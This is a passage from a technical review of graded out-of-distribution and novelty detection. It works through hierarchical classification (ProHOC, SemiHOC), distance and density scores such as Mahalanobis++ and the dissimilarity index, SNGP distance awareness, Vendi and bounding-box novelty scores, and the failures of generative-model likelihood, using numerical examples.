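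Jaziri and colleagues also tried K-means, which groups vectors without labels, and gave it the number of kinds to look for. Accuracy fell to 51% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis score alone gave 49% on CIFAR-10.

The labelled version can recognise only the kinds of shift it was trained on, and its test examples came from those same kinds. If it meets fog for the first time, it has no "fog" output and will classify the picture under black patches or butterflies, just as an animal classifier might label a keyboard a cat. A team could use such a network to sort faults it has already seen, such as a cracked lens or an old scanner, but would still need a separate detector for new ones.

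Even a perfect vector can't rank inputs until someone decides how much each axis counts. Whether an input at (3, 1) is more novel than one at (1, 3) depends on the weights given to meaning and appearance. For ranking, the vector's main use is to let people choose those weights openly or grade each axis separately.

### Near, far and the price of a mistake

A coarser way to grade inputs is to use three labels (ID, near-OOD and far-OOD) instead of the usual two. The semantic surprise vector, proposed in 2025 for this task, scores an input on conformity, novelty and ambiguity, and a final classifier uses the three scores to assign a label. The underlying network learns from a class hierarchy to place related classes close together in feature space, so "near" and "far" refer to similarity in meaning.

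When inputs are labeled ID, near-OOD or far-OOD, some mistakes are worse than others, but accuracy counts them all equally. Suppose the penalty is 10 for accepting a far-OOD input as ID, 5 for accepting a near-OOD input, 2 for a false alarm, and 1 for confusing near with far. On 100 inputs, one detector makes ten mistakes, all of them confusions between near and far, so its accuracy is 90% and its total penalty is 10. Another makes only four mistakes, but all four accept far-OOD inputs as ID, so its accuracy is 96% and its total penalty is 40.

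Normalised semantic risk, the measure that accompanies the semantic surprise vector, follows this idea by giving more serious mistakes more weight, so a lower score is better. With CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as near-OOD and the house numbers of SVHN as far-OOD, the method's risk was 0.36, compared with 0.44 for a network trained with an earlier method, PALM. The newer method had the lower risk in 17 of 20 combinations of near and far datasets. Its sorting of inputs into the three groups was still far from reliable. In the main comparison, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.50 for ID inputs, 0.64 for near-OOD and 0.45 for far-OOD.

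A cost-weighted result depends on the costs chosen, which would differ between a hospital and a photo app. It also depends on how the final classifier learned what "near" and "far" mean. If its only labelled far-OOD examples are house numbers, it may learn to recognise house numbers, and then the result is weak evidence about far-OOD inputs from a new source. Other graded fits can also learn a dataset's identity. A convincing test would keep whole datasets, not just individual pictures, out of the final classifier's training.

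### A dog, breed unknown

Class hierarchies offer a way to grade differences in meaning without a score. If the known classes form a tree, a detector can assign each input the most specific category that still fits. It would label an unfamiliar breed "a dog, breed unknown". It might label a fox "an animal, kind unknown", and for a keyboard it would stop at the root of the tree. The higher the label is in the tree, the further the input is from the known classes. The label also gives the reader some information about what the input is.

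Placing an unfamiliar object in a broad category can affect how a system responds to it. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, give the example of a self-driving car that can recognize bicycles, mopeds and electric scooters and encounters a unicycle. The label "slow-moving vehicle, type unknown" may be enough for the car to respond, while "unknown object" gives it little to act on.

In *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) set out the task for images and proposed two approaches. Their ImageNet test had 1,000 known classes, 396 broader categories above them, and about 16,000 new classes. The detector should assign each new class to its closest known category.

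In the top-down approach, a classifier at the root chooses between, say, animals and vehicles, another chooses between cats and dogs, and so on. If the probabilities at some point are too close to equal, the process stops and returns the current category. Mistakes accumulate on the way down. If each of four decisions is right 90% of the time, all four are right only 66% of the time.

The flat approach adds an extra class under each category, such as "new cat" or "new animal", and makes a single choice among all the classes. There are no training pictures of new cats, so Lee and colleagues create some by temporarily removing known classes from the tree. If they remove "Persian cat", pictures of Persian cats become examples of "new cat", and if they remove "cat" altogether, the same pictures become examples of "new animal". The flat approach worked better than the top-down one on deep trees,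 and combining the two worked better still.

In ProHOC, Wallin and colleagues train a separate network for each depth of the tree, without using invented training examples. One network learns to tell dogs from cats, and another learns to tell breeds apart. Given a new breed, the first network should classify it as a dog, and the second should be uncertain which breed it is. The method converts that uncertainty into a probability.

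Suppose that the known dogs are beagles and poodles, and that the broad network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for some picture. The breed network gives 0.4 to beagle, 0.4 to poodle and 0.2 to the various cats. ProHOC then calculates the following:

- The two dog breeds are equally likely, so the entropy between them, a measure of indecision, is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.
- The breed network put 0.2 of its probability outside the dogs.
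- The sum, 0.89, is the weight for "new dog". The weights for beagle and poodle stay at 0.4 each.
- Dividing by the total of 1.69 gives 53% for "new dog" and 24% for each known breed, given that the picture shows a dog.
- Multiplying by the 0.9 from the broad network gives about 47% for "new dog" and 21% for each known breed.

For a picture of an ordinary beagle, the breed network might give 0.97 to beagle, 0.02 to poodle and 0.01 to the cats. Given that the picture shows a dog, the same calculation gives "new dog" a probability of only about 10%.

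ProHOC returns the answer with the smallest expected distance from the truth, counted in steps along the tree, which is not always the most probable answer. Suppose the probabilities are 40% for beagle, 35% for poodle and 25% for a new kind of dog. "Beagle" is the most probable answer, but it is two steps from "poodle" and one step from "dog", so its expected distance is 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.95. "Dog" is one step from either breed, so its expected distance is 0.75, and ProHOC returns it instead.

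Wallin and colleagues tested ProHOC on three datasets from which they had removed some classes. For pictures of the removed classes, the table shows the average distance between the answer and the right category, and how often ProHOC found exactly the right category.

| Dataset | Distance if the network always names a known class | Distance with ProHOC | Exactly right with ProHOC |
|---|---|---|---|
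| SimpleHierImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 2.12 | 1.45 | 30% |
| iNaturalist19 (species) | 2.23 | 1.10 | 36% |
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | 2.00 | 1.21 | 23% |

Fewer than 40% of the answers were exactly right, but on average they were only one or one and a half steps off. An earlier top-down detector did worse on all three datasets, with distances of 1.78, 1.76 and 1.48, even though Wallin and colleagues tuned its thresholds on the test data.

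The method's caution about new classes made it less accurate on known ones. On iNaturalist19, the share of known species it named correctly fell from 72% to 58%. But the average distance between its answers and the truth for known species improved a little, from 0.85 to 0.78, because a vague answer in the right branch is closer to the truth than the wrong species.

Inputs from outside the tree were much easier to detect than unknown variants of an aircraft such as the Boeing 747. An extended version of ProHOC stopped at the root for 78% to 94% of pictures from three datasets unrelated to aircraft.

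### Unlabelled pictures and a confusion that remains

A detector in use collects many unlabelled pictures, some of known classes and some of new ones. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) train on such a mixture in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*. Their method, SemiHOC, uses ProHOC's predictions as provisional labels for the unlabelled pictures.

This works badly if done naively. When ProHOC named a known species, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but when it named a broader category, confidence did not indicate accuracy. Still, 59% of these broader answers were either exactly right or an ancestor of the right category. The most common outcome, at 40%, was a category one level too broad.

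SemiHOC therefore uses looser labels. It adds the probabilities of a category and everything below it, and if the sum exceeds 95%, it labels the picture as belonging somewhere in that branch. "Some kind of dog" is a safe label for a picture of a new breed, whereas "new dog" and "beagle" may both be wrong. As training went on, pictures of new classes tended to receive labels that were too specific, so the method also stops assigning a label after the first group of pictures has received it.

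On iNaturalist19, SemiHOC's average distance over known and new species was 0.69 with 20 labelled pictures per species and 0.63 with 50. ProHOC, using the same pretrained features and every available label, had 0.71. SemiHOC's result was weaker for everyday objects. Even with 50 labels per class, its answers for new classes were 1.55 steps off on average, compared with 1.36 for the fully labelled version.

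Part of the gain arose because the unlabelled training pictures contained the same new classes as the test, so those classes were no longer unseen at test time. Wallin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave truly unseen classes to future work. A wildlife survey that keeps photographing the same few unknown species might see a similar benefit, but a system that has to handle unfamiliar inputs that each appear only once might not.

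"A dog, breed unknown" is also ambiguous. The breed may be new, or the photograph may be too dark to show that the dog is a beagle. In the beagle-or-poodle calculation above, ProHOC answered "dog" although the two known breeds together had a probability of 75%. Wallin and colleagues say that separating new classes from uncertain known ones is an open problem. The problem is serious for anyone grading novelty, because a dark photograph of a beagle is not novel in meaning.

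The approach also applies to data other than pictures. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025) describes a hierarchical classifier for human activity recognition and measures how close the classifier's answer is to the place in the tree where an unknown activity belongs. Of the unknown activities, it classified running worst, but its answers were still very close to the right place because it mistook running for a very similar activity. Running would be the detector's worst failure on a yes-or-no test, but only a small one when measured by distance in the tree.

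These distances depend on how the tree is built. In a hierarchy built from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, "laptop computer" and "computer keyboard" are nine steps apart, although most laptops have a visible keyboard. Analog and digital clocks are neighbours but look very different. Wallin and colleagues rearranged the tree to follow visual similarity before running their tests on everyday objects. That made the task fairer for a network given only pictures, but the distances in those tests now measure a mix of meaning and appearance. Steps also differ in size. One step may lead from an aircraft family to a single variant in one tree, and from a kingdom of living things to a phylum in another. In any of these trees, the right answer for the pencil sketch of a beagle is "beagle", so its distance is zero however little it looks like a photograph.

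## Scoring novelty by distance and by the amount of nearby training data

A class tree measures only differences in meaning, and only in whole steps. Many detectors instead describe each input by a list of numbers and compute how far it lies from the training inputs. For an environmental map, the numbers may be temperature and rainfall. For photographs, they are usually the network's feature vector rather than the pixel values, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value but not the subject. The distance between feature vectors can reflect only the differences that the network preserved, which is why Li and colleagues' detector could barely tell dogs from cats.

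### Five training points and three queries

Suppose that a single number describes each input and that the training inputs lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Three new inputs arrive, at 3.5, 6 and 10.5. Write xᵢ for a training input, n for the number of training inputs, and ‖x − xᵢ‖ for the distance between x and xᵢ. The simplest distance scores are:

- **Nearest-neighbour distance:** the smallest ‖x − xᵢ‖.
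- **k-th-neighbour distance:** the k-th smallest ‖x − xᵢ‖.
- **Average distance:** (1/n) Σᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖.

| Score | Query at 3.5 | Query at 6 | Query at 10.5 | Most novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Second neighbour (k = 2) | 1.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Average distance | 2.9 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 10.5 |

With the nearest-neighbour score, one training example is enough to make nearby inputs count as familiar. That is reasonable if the point at 10 is a rare but genuine case, but not if it is a recording error. The score is also sensitive to single examples, so if a new sample of training data missed the point at 10, the distance for 10.5 would jump from 0.5 to 7.5.

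Using the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour prevents a single erroneous training example from making an input look familiar, because k examples must be nearby. But it also makes members of small groups look unfamiliar. With k = 50, even a typical member of a class with 20 training pictures has its fiftieth neighbour in another class.

Average distance works best when the training data form a single clump, which they don't here. The training point at 10 has an average distance of 6.8 from the training data (counting itself), so it scores as more novel than the query at 6, even though the query falls in a gap in the training data.

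### Mahalanobis distance and its variants

All three scores need the training vectors, or a sample of them, at test time. The Mahalanobis score replaces them with a summary. It uses the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread around their class means in each direction. For an input with feature vector φ(x), the score is

M(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

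The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by its spread. A deviation of 2 therefore adds much less to the distance in a direction where training features vary by 10 than in one where they vary by 0.1.

In the five-point example, the scores depend on how the points are divided into classes. If all five points belong to one class, the mean is 3.2 and the variance is 12.56, so the queries at 3.5, 6 and 10.5 score 0.01, 0.62 and 4.24. If the points from 0 to 3 form one class and the point at 10 forms another, the means are 1.5 and 10 and the shared variance is 1. The scores become 4, 16 and 0.25, so the query at 10.5 goes from the most novel to the least.

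The score assumes that every class forms a Gaussian cloud (a multidimensional bell curve) and that all the clouds have the same shape. In the second calculation, the class with a single example had no spread of its own, so it borrowed the other class's spread. Müller and Hein (2025) tested this assumption on ImageNet classifiers in *Mahalanobis++* and found that it often fails. In one strong network, SwinV2-B, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes, than Gaussian clouds would allow.

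Those lengths distorted the scores. Inputs with long feature vectors scored as novel and those with short ones as familiar, whether they were ID or OOD. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector could accept them even though they were among the least natural images in the test. Accepting them is a ranking error as well as a detection error, because a black square should be further from ImageNet than almost any photograph.

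Müller and Hein fix this by dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only direction counts. With SwinV2-B, the share of NINCO's OOD images accepted at the usual 95% threshold fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the number of kinds of simple artificial image that the detector failed on fell from 10 out of 17 to 0. Across 44 networks and five OOD datasets, the average false positive rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for a k-th-neighbour score. Two of the three networks that did not benefit came from a training recipe that already produces well-behaved lengths.

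The relative Mahalanobis score is an earlier fix, designed for near-OOD inputs. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training data regardless of class and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from M(x). The difference mostly measures the part of the deviation that is relevant to class. Its false positive rate averaged 41.8% over the same 44 networks, or 38.9% with normalised features.

The subtraction has a drawback for grading how unfamiliar an input is. If a feature has the same mean in every class and varies independently of the other features, it adds the same amount to both distances and cancels out, however extreme its value. If that feature tracked brightness, the relative score would not rise as a photograph grew brighter. This would be useful for finding new breeds of dog, but not for checking a camera's exposure.

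Müller and Hein tested all of these variants only as binary detectors and did not check how they order the OOD inputs.

### The dissimilarity index

People who make environmental maps have a more literal version of the problem. They measure something, such as soil type, at a limited number of sites, train a model to predict it from climate and terrain, and then apply the model to a whole continent. Some of the continent will resemble none of the sites. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a dissimilarity index for each location on such a map:

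1. Put every predictor on the same scale by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the trained model. For a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), they measure importance by how much the error grows when the values of that predictor are shuffled.
3. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training site in this weighted space.
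4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training sites.

An index of 0 means that the location has the same weighted predictor values as some training site. An index above 1 means that the location's distance to its nearest training site is greater than the average distance between training sites.

The weights in the second step determine how much each difference counts. If temperature has a weight of 4 and rainfall a weight of 1, a place one standard deviation warmer than a site is 4 units away, farther than a place three standard deviations wetter, which is 3 units away. The weights come from the model, so nobody has to choose them by hand, but they are only as good as the model. A predictor that hardly varied among the training sites may get a low weight even if it matters a great deal elsewhere.

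With a single predictor, scaling and weighting multiply every distance by the same factor, so they cancel out of the index. The average distance between pairs of the five training points is 4.4, so the index is 0.5/4.4 ≈ 0.11 for the queries at 3.5 and 10.5, and 3/4.4 ≈ 0.68 for the one at 6. Dividing by 4.4 can't change the order of the queries within one model, but it makes the numbers easier to read and to compare between models.

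Meyer and Pebesma also turn the index into a yes-or-no map, the area of applicability. Cross-validation, the usual way to estimate a model's error, splits the training sites into groups (folds) and predicts each group from the rest. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index for each training site, ignoring sites in its own fold, and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the sites fall below. They chose 95% after trying several cutoffs on 972 simulated maps of Europe. With that cutoff, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average, while the error outside it was much higher. Mapmakers can also fit expected error directly to the continuous index.

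### Counting the training points nearby

The queries at 3.5 and 10.5 have the same dissimilarity index, although 3.5 is next to a row of four training points and 10.5 is next to only one. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, argue that the amount of nearby data should count along with the distance to the closest example. In their classification example, a new point's nearest neighbour belongs to class 3, but most of the training points a little further out belong to class 2. The point looks safe because its nearest neighbour is close, but its likely label depends on which neighbours the model uses.

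Their local point density is a plain count:

1. Scale and weight the predictors as for the dissimilarity index.
2. Compute the index for every training site, again ignoring sites in the same fold.
3. Discard outliers, which are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile, and take the largest remaining value as the similarity threshold.
4. For each new location, count the training sites that lie within this threshold.

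With a radius of 2.5, the query at 3.5 has three training points nearby (1, 2 and 3), the query at 10.5 has one, and the query at 6 has none. These counts break the tie, and the query at 3.5 is now the most familiar.

The neighbour counts depend heavily on the radius. If each of the five points is its own fold, their nearest distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7. Schumacher and colleagues' rule discards the 7 and sets the radius at 1, so 3.5 and 10.5 have one neighbour each and tie again. The 95% rule, with the usual interpolation, sets the radius at 5.8, so 6 has as many neighbours as 3.5. Five points are too few for either rule, but a sparse region of a large dataset may contain no more than that.

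Schumacher and colleagues tested the density on a simulated environmental variable across Europe, so they knew the true value at all 82,405 map cells. They trained one model on 100 randomly placed sites and another on 100 sites in ten tight clusters. Predictions tended to be better where more training points were nearby, and the number of nearby points added information that the distance to the nearest one did not provide.

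However, the counts are of little use for comparing models. The average training site had 26 similar sites in the clustered design and 15 in the random one, yet the clustered model made larger errors within its area of applicability (0.078, against 0.044 for the random model). Its sites had many neighbours because they were crowded together, and the threshold that defines "similar" also differs between the models.

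Density also can't rank inputs that have no training points within the radius, which is where distance is most useful. Queries at 6 and 600 both have zero neighbours within 2.5, although their nearest training points are 3 and 590 away. One sensible combination would rank inputs by neighbour count when they have neighbours within the radius, and by distance when they have none.

### Distance awareness

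The scores so far sit beside the model. A classifier could also report less confidence for inputs that are further from its training data. Two papers on one method made this into a definition: Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, and Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. A classifier is input distance aware if some summary u(x) of its predictions, such as their entropy or variance, satisfies

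u(x) = v(d(x, X_ID)),

where v is a monotonic function and d(x, X_ID) is the average distance from x to the training data. The 2020 version averages squared distances and the 2022 version plain ones. Both use whatever metric suits the data.

This definition describes graded detection without using the term, because it requires inputs to be in the right order as well as on the right side of a threshold. Ordinary classifiers don't satisfy it because their logits depend on where an input lies relative to the boundaries between classes. The "cat" logit can keep rising as an input moves away from the dog examples, even when the input is already far from every cat example.

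Liu and colleagues motivate the definition with a worst-case argument. A classifier learns nothing in training about how labels behave outside its training domain, so they look for the prediction with the smallest loss under the least favourable possibility. With q(x) for the probability that x belongs to the training domain and K for the number of classes, the answer for each class y is

p(y | x) = q(x) · p_ID(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) · 1/K.

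The classifier gave the keyboard from the first section a 94% probability of being a cat. If q(x) were 0.1, the formula would lower that to 0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 1/3, or about 39%. This requires a good estimate of q(x), which in turn requires a measure of distance from the training data. Liu and colleagues concede that the worst case is too pessimistic for near-OOD inputs. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has seen no pickup trucks, but "truck" is still a better guess for one than "frog".

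A Gaussian process (GP) is a good example of a distance-aware model. It predicts by comparing a new input with every training input. A common measure of similarity between inputs at distance r is exp(−r²/2). With this measure, the variance of the prediction is close to 0 at a training point and rises towards 1 as the input moves away from all the training points.

For the five-point example, a noise-free GP with this similarity has a variance of 0.13 at 3.5, almost exactly 1 at 6, and 0.22 at 10.5. This order matches the one given by local point density at a radius of 2.5, and is arguably the best so far. But the definition requires the variance to be a monotonic function of average distance, and here the variance rises and then falls as the average distance increases from 2.9 to 4.4 to 7.3. The definition fits data in one clump. To serve as a standard for ranking inputs when the data has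 gaps, it would need a more local measure than the average.

### Feature collapse and SNGP

A GP generalises poorly on raw pixels, so it is usually applied to a neural network's feature vectors instead. This works only if different inputs have different features. Training does not require a classifier to preserve these differences, so it may map very different inputs to the same feature vector, a problem called feature collapse. For example, if a keyboard and a cat have the same feature vector, nothing computed from that vector can distinguish them.

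*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) offers some evidence that tight clusters can harm OOD detection. Adding a penalty that pulls each class's features towards their centre made it worse. Mahalanobis distances on normalised features from several depths of the network, without that penalty, did better.

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), the method in Liu and colleagues' two papers, changes an ordinary network in two places. The change to the hidden layers is meant to prevent collapse:

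1. After each training step, estimate the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. This is its spectral norm.
2. If the norm exceeds a chosen bound c, shrink the whole matrix until the norm equals c.

This helps because modern networks mostly consist of residual blocks. A block computes x + g(x), its input plus a learned correction. If g changes more slowly than x does, the correction cannot cancel the difference between two inputs, so their outputs stay apart.

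The other change replaces the final layer with an approximate GP:

1. Pass the feature vector through a fixed set of random cosine functions, whose products approximate the GP's similarity measure.
2. Learn weights that turn these values into logits, as in an ordinary final layer.
3. In the last pass through the training data, add up a matrix that records which combinations of the cosine values the training data cover.
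4. For a new input, use the matrix to compute a variance, which is high for combinations that the training data rarely produced.
5. Divide the logits by √(1 + (π/8) × variance) and apply the softmax.

With the keyboard's logits of 4, 1 and 0, a variance of 20 gives a divisor of about 2.98, which lowers the probability of "cat" from 94% to 62%. Far from the training data, the logits also shrink towards zero, which lowers the probability further.

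Liu and colleagues use a toy problem to show why both changes matter. The training data form two interlocking crescents, with a separate patch of OOD points. With only the GP layer, the network still mapped OOD points close to training points and made confident predictions for them. With only spectral normalisation, the features preserved the distances between inputs, but the ordinary final layer did not use those distances. With both changes, confidence fell with distance from the crescents. On larger image and language tasks, they compared SNGP with other methods on accuracy, calibration and binary OOD detection.

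### What the guarantee requires

The theory behind the hidden layers is a pair of bounds. For a network h and a metric d on inputs,

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′).

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound keeps trivial changes to the input from moving the features too far. If each correction g changes at most α times as much as its input, with α below 1, then a stack of m residual blocks satisfies the bounds with L₁ = (1 − α)ᵐ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᵐ.

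The ratio of L₂ to L₁ determines how well the bounds can rank inputs. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, the ratio is about 7.4, so one input must be more than 7.4 times as far from a training example as another before the bounds guarantee that its features are also further away. With α = 0.5, the ratio is about 59,000, which makes the guarantee useless for ranking.

In practice, networks don't meet even those conditions. The result requires feature vectors with as many dimensions as the input, but image classifiers use far fewer. Liu and colleagues say that strict preservation is impossible and probably undesirable, since a very tight bound leaves the network little room to learn, and they treat c as a setting to tune. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses a bound of 6.0 in its experiments, far above the theoretical limit of 1. SNGP may still work well at that setting,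 but the proof no longer applies.

The metric is a larger problem. Liu and colleagues assume that d is "suitable", by which they mean that it reflects meaningful differences. For sentences, they want d to compare meanings rather than count differing letters. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) assumes a metric under which any two inputs at a positive distance differ in meaning, so a photograph and a slightly brighter copy would have to be at distance zero.

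Spectral normalisation does not supply such a metric. It limits how far a layer can stretch ordinary Euclidean distance, which for a network that takes in pixels is distance between pixel values. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually make the features reflect meaning, because they keep the network from being too sensitive to noise or insensitive to real changes. This is a plausible expectation about trained networks, but the proof does not establish it. SNGP can keep a network from discarding distances, but its designer still has to decide which distances to preserve.

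### Where SNGP stands in 2026

SNGP remains a standard method. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, ranks it among the strongest methods that use a single network, with detection about as good as an ensemble's and little more computation than one prediction requires. The survey also notes that quite different networks may fit the training data equally well, and that a single SNGP model does not capture the disagreement between them.

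*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained SNGP on images of white blood cells and of amyloid plaques. On images from other datasets, SNGP's predictions had higher entropy than those of an ordinary network or of one that repeats each prediction with random units switched off. The test again compared ID with OOD images.

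The best evidence about how well methods rank inputs comes from Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated artificial answers from three known random processes, so they could calculate how uncertain a model ought to be at every input, given the examples it had seen. They then checked how well each of 17 methods ranked the inputs by that uncertainty. A version of SNGP for numerical predictions came in the top three for all three processes, behind or beside two GP methods.

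Deep kernel learning, which puts a GP on network features without limiting the weights, did not make the top three. This fits the idea that preserving distances helps, although the two methods differ in other ways. The test covered small tabular datasets, not photographs, and its reference ordering ranked inputs by expected error due to limited knowledge, which often rises with distance but is not the same as distance.

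### Novelty as added diversity

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask how much more varied a class would become if the new input joined it. They measure variety with the Vendi score, which works roughly as a count of distinct items. For N feature vectors of length 1, let K be the table of cosine similarities between all pairs, with every entry divided by N. One version of the Vendi score is

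VS = 1 / (sum of the squared entries of K).

Two identical vectors give VS = 1, and two at right angles give VS = 2. An input's novelty with respect to a class is the log of the class's VS with the input included minus the log of its VS without the input.

If a class has two identical training vectors, its VS is 1. Adding a third copy leaves VS at 1, so the novelty is 0. Adding a vector at 60 degrees instead raises VS to 1.5, a novelty of 0.41, and adding one at 90 degrees raises it to 1.8, a novelty of 0.59. The score rises smoothly with the angle up to 90 degrees and then falls, because the formula squares the similarities. A vector pointing in exactly the opposite direction would therefore count as another copy.

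The full score adds up the novelty for the classifier's most probable classes, weighting each class by its size and by its probability raised to a power γ. An optional correction subtracts the novelty relative to the whole training set. The method keeps only the main direction of each class for speed.

Because of the weighting, the score depends on the classifier's certainty as well as on distance. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an input is equally novel with respect to two classes of the same size. If the classifier is certain of one class, the weights add up to 1. If it gives each class a probability of 0.5, the weights add up to 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41, and the input scores 41% higher at the same distance.

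On the OpenOOD benchmark, the method's false positive rate averaged 39.0% across three networks trained on ImageNet-1K, compared with 45.1% for the normalised relative Mahalanobis score and 53.3% for a k-th-neighbour score. The method did no worse with 1% of the training data than with all of it, which suggests that the main direction of a class is easy to estimate.

Pasarkar and Dieng describe their output as a continuous score that is larger for more novel inputs, but they tested only binary detection. The AUROC was 0.75 on SSB-hard and 0.86 on NINCO, the near-OOD sets, and between 0.92 and 0.97 on the far-OOD sets. These results do not establish that the score ranks far-OOD inputs as more novel than near-OOD ones, because AUROC was never computed between the two groups.

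### Counting neurons outside their usual range

Another recent score records the range of values that each part of the network took during training and checks how far a new input falls outside. Earlier versions gave only a yes-or-no answer. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turned it into a number, with "graded novelty assessment" as an explicit aim:

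1. Choose the values to monitor. For an image network these include the final feature vector and, for each channel of some earlier layers, its minimum, its maximum and the share of positions at which it is active.
2. Divide the training images of each class into clusters with similar activity.
3. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every monitored quantity. These ranges form a box.
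4. For a new input, compare its values with each box of the predicted class and keep the best match.

The score is either the number of values outside their range or the total amount by which they fall outside it. These two scores can rank inputs differently. Suppose a box has the ranges 0 to 1, 2 to 4 and 5 to 6. An input with the values 1.5, 3 and 9 breaks two ranges by a total of 3.5. An input with the values 1.1, 4.1 and 6.1 breaks all three, but by a total of only 0.3. The second input is more novel by count, but the first is far more novel by total.

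Whether the score reflects gaps in the training data depends on how the points are clustered. If the five training points from earlier share a single box from 0 to 10, the query at 6 lies inside it and scores 0. If the points from 0 to 3 have one box and the point at 10 has another, and the query is compared with both, it lies 3 beyond the nearer one. Everything inside a box scores 0, however sparse the training data are there, so the method measures distance from the edge of the data but not density.

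With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the total-exceedance score had an AUROC of 0.95 on far-OOD images and 0.91 on near-OOD images, against 0.93 and 0.91 for a k-th-neighbour score. With CIFAR-100, its AUROC was higher than the k-th-neighbour score's on far-OOD images (0.87 against 0.82) but lower on near-OOD images (0.77 against 0.80). Averaging the scores over classes, weighted by class probability, closed the near-OOD gap.

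On CIFAR-100, adding the last three layers of each block to the final feature vector raised the count's far-OOD AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90 but lowered its near-OOD AUROC from 0.80 to 0.77. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which distinguish house numbers from photographs but not one kind of animal from another. The choice of layers therefore also affects how much the score reflects appearance rather than meaning.

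Yahiaoui and colleagues, like Pasarkar and Dieng, reported AUROC and false positive rates but did not check whether their scores ranked far OOD inputs above near ones. Both teams had already scored the near and far images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so without a new experiment they could have counted how often a far image outscored a near one.

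## Scoring novelty by likelihood, reconstruction and model uncertainty

Counting the training points near an input gives a crude estimate of density, which is probability per unit of volume. A generative model learns a density p(x) for every possible input x, and −log p(x) can serve as a novelty score that is higher for inputs in sparsely populated regions. Bishop proposed using density models this way in 1994, to determine when a classifier should withhold its prediction.

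### House numbers under a CIFAR-10 model

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that scoring novelty by likelihood can fail badly on images. Their main example was Glow, a reversible network that turns images into simple random noise and allows the density to be calculated exactly. They reported bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher density.

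| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model was not trained on house numbers, yet it gave a typical house-number image a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

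Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, had the same problem. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers higher densities than faces, and one trained on ImageNet gave house numbers and both CIFAR datasets higher densities than ImageNet test images. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher densities than house numbers, so the effect is not symmetric.

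Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the difference largely to simple statistics. Images of house numbers have a similar average pixel value to CIFAR-10 images, but their pixel values vary less, so they sit nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. For example, if the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all points from another source with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.1 will have higher densities than a typical training point.

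Likelihood can fail at ranking inputs by unfamiliarity as well as at detecting unfamiliar ones. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for the likelihood of a diffusion model with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The AUROC was 0.521 for CIFAR-100 and 0.091 for house numbers, so the far dataset tended to score as much more familiar than the near one. Reversing the sign of the score would raise 0.091 to 0.909, but it would make other results worse. With faces as the ID data, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 would fall from 0.814 to 0.186.

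### The densest point is not a typical one

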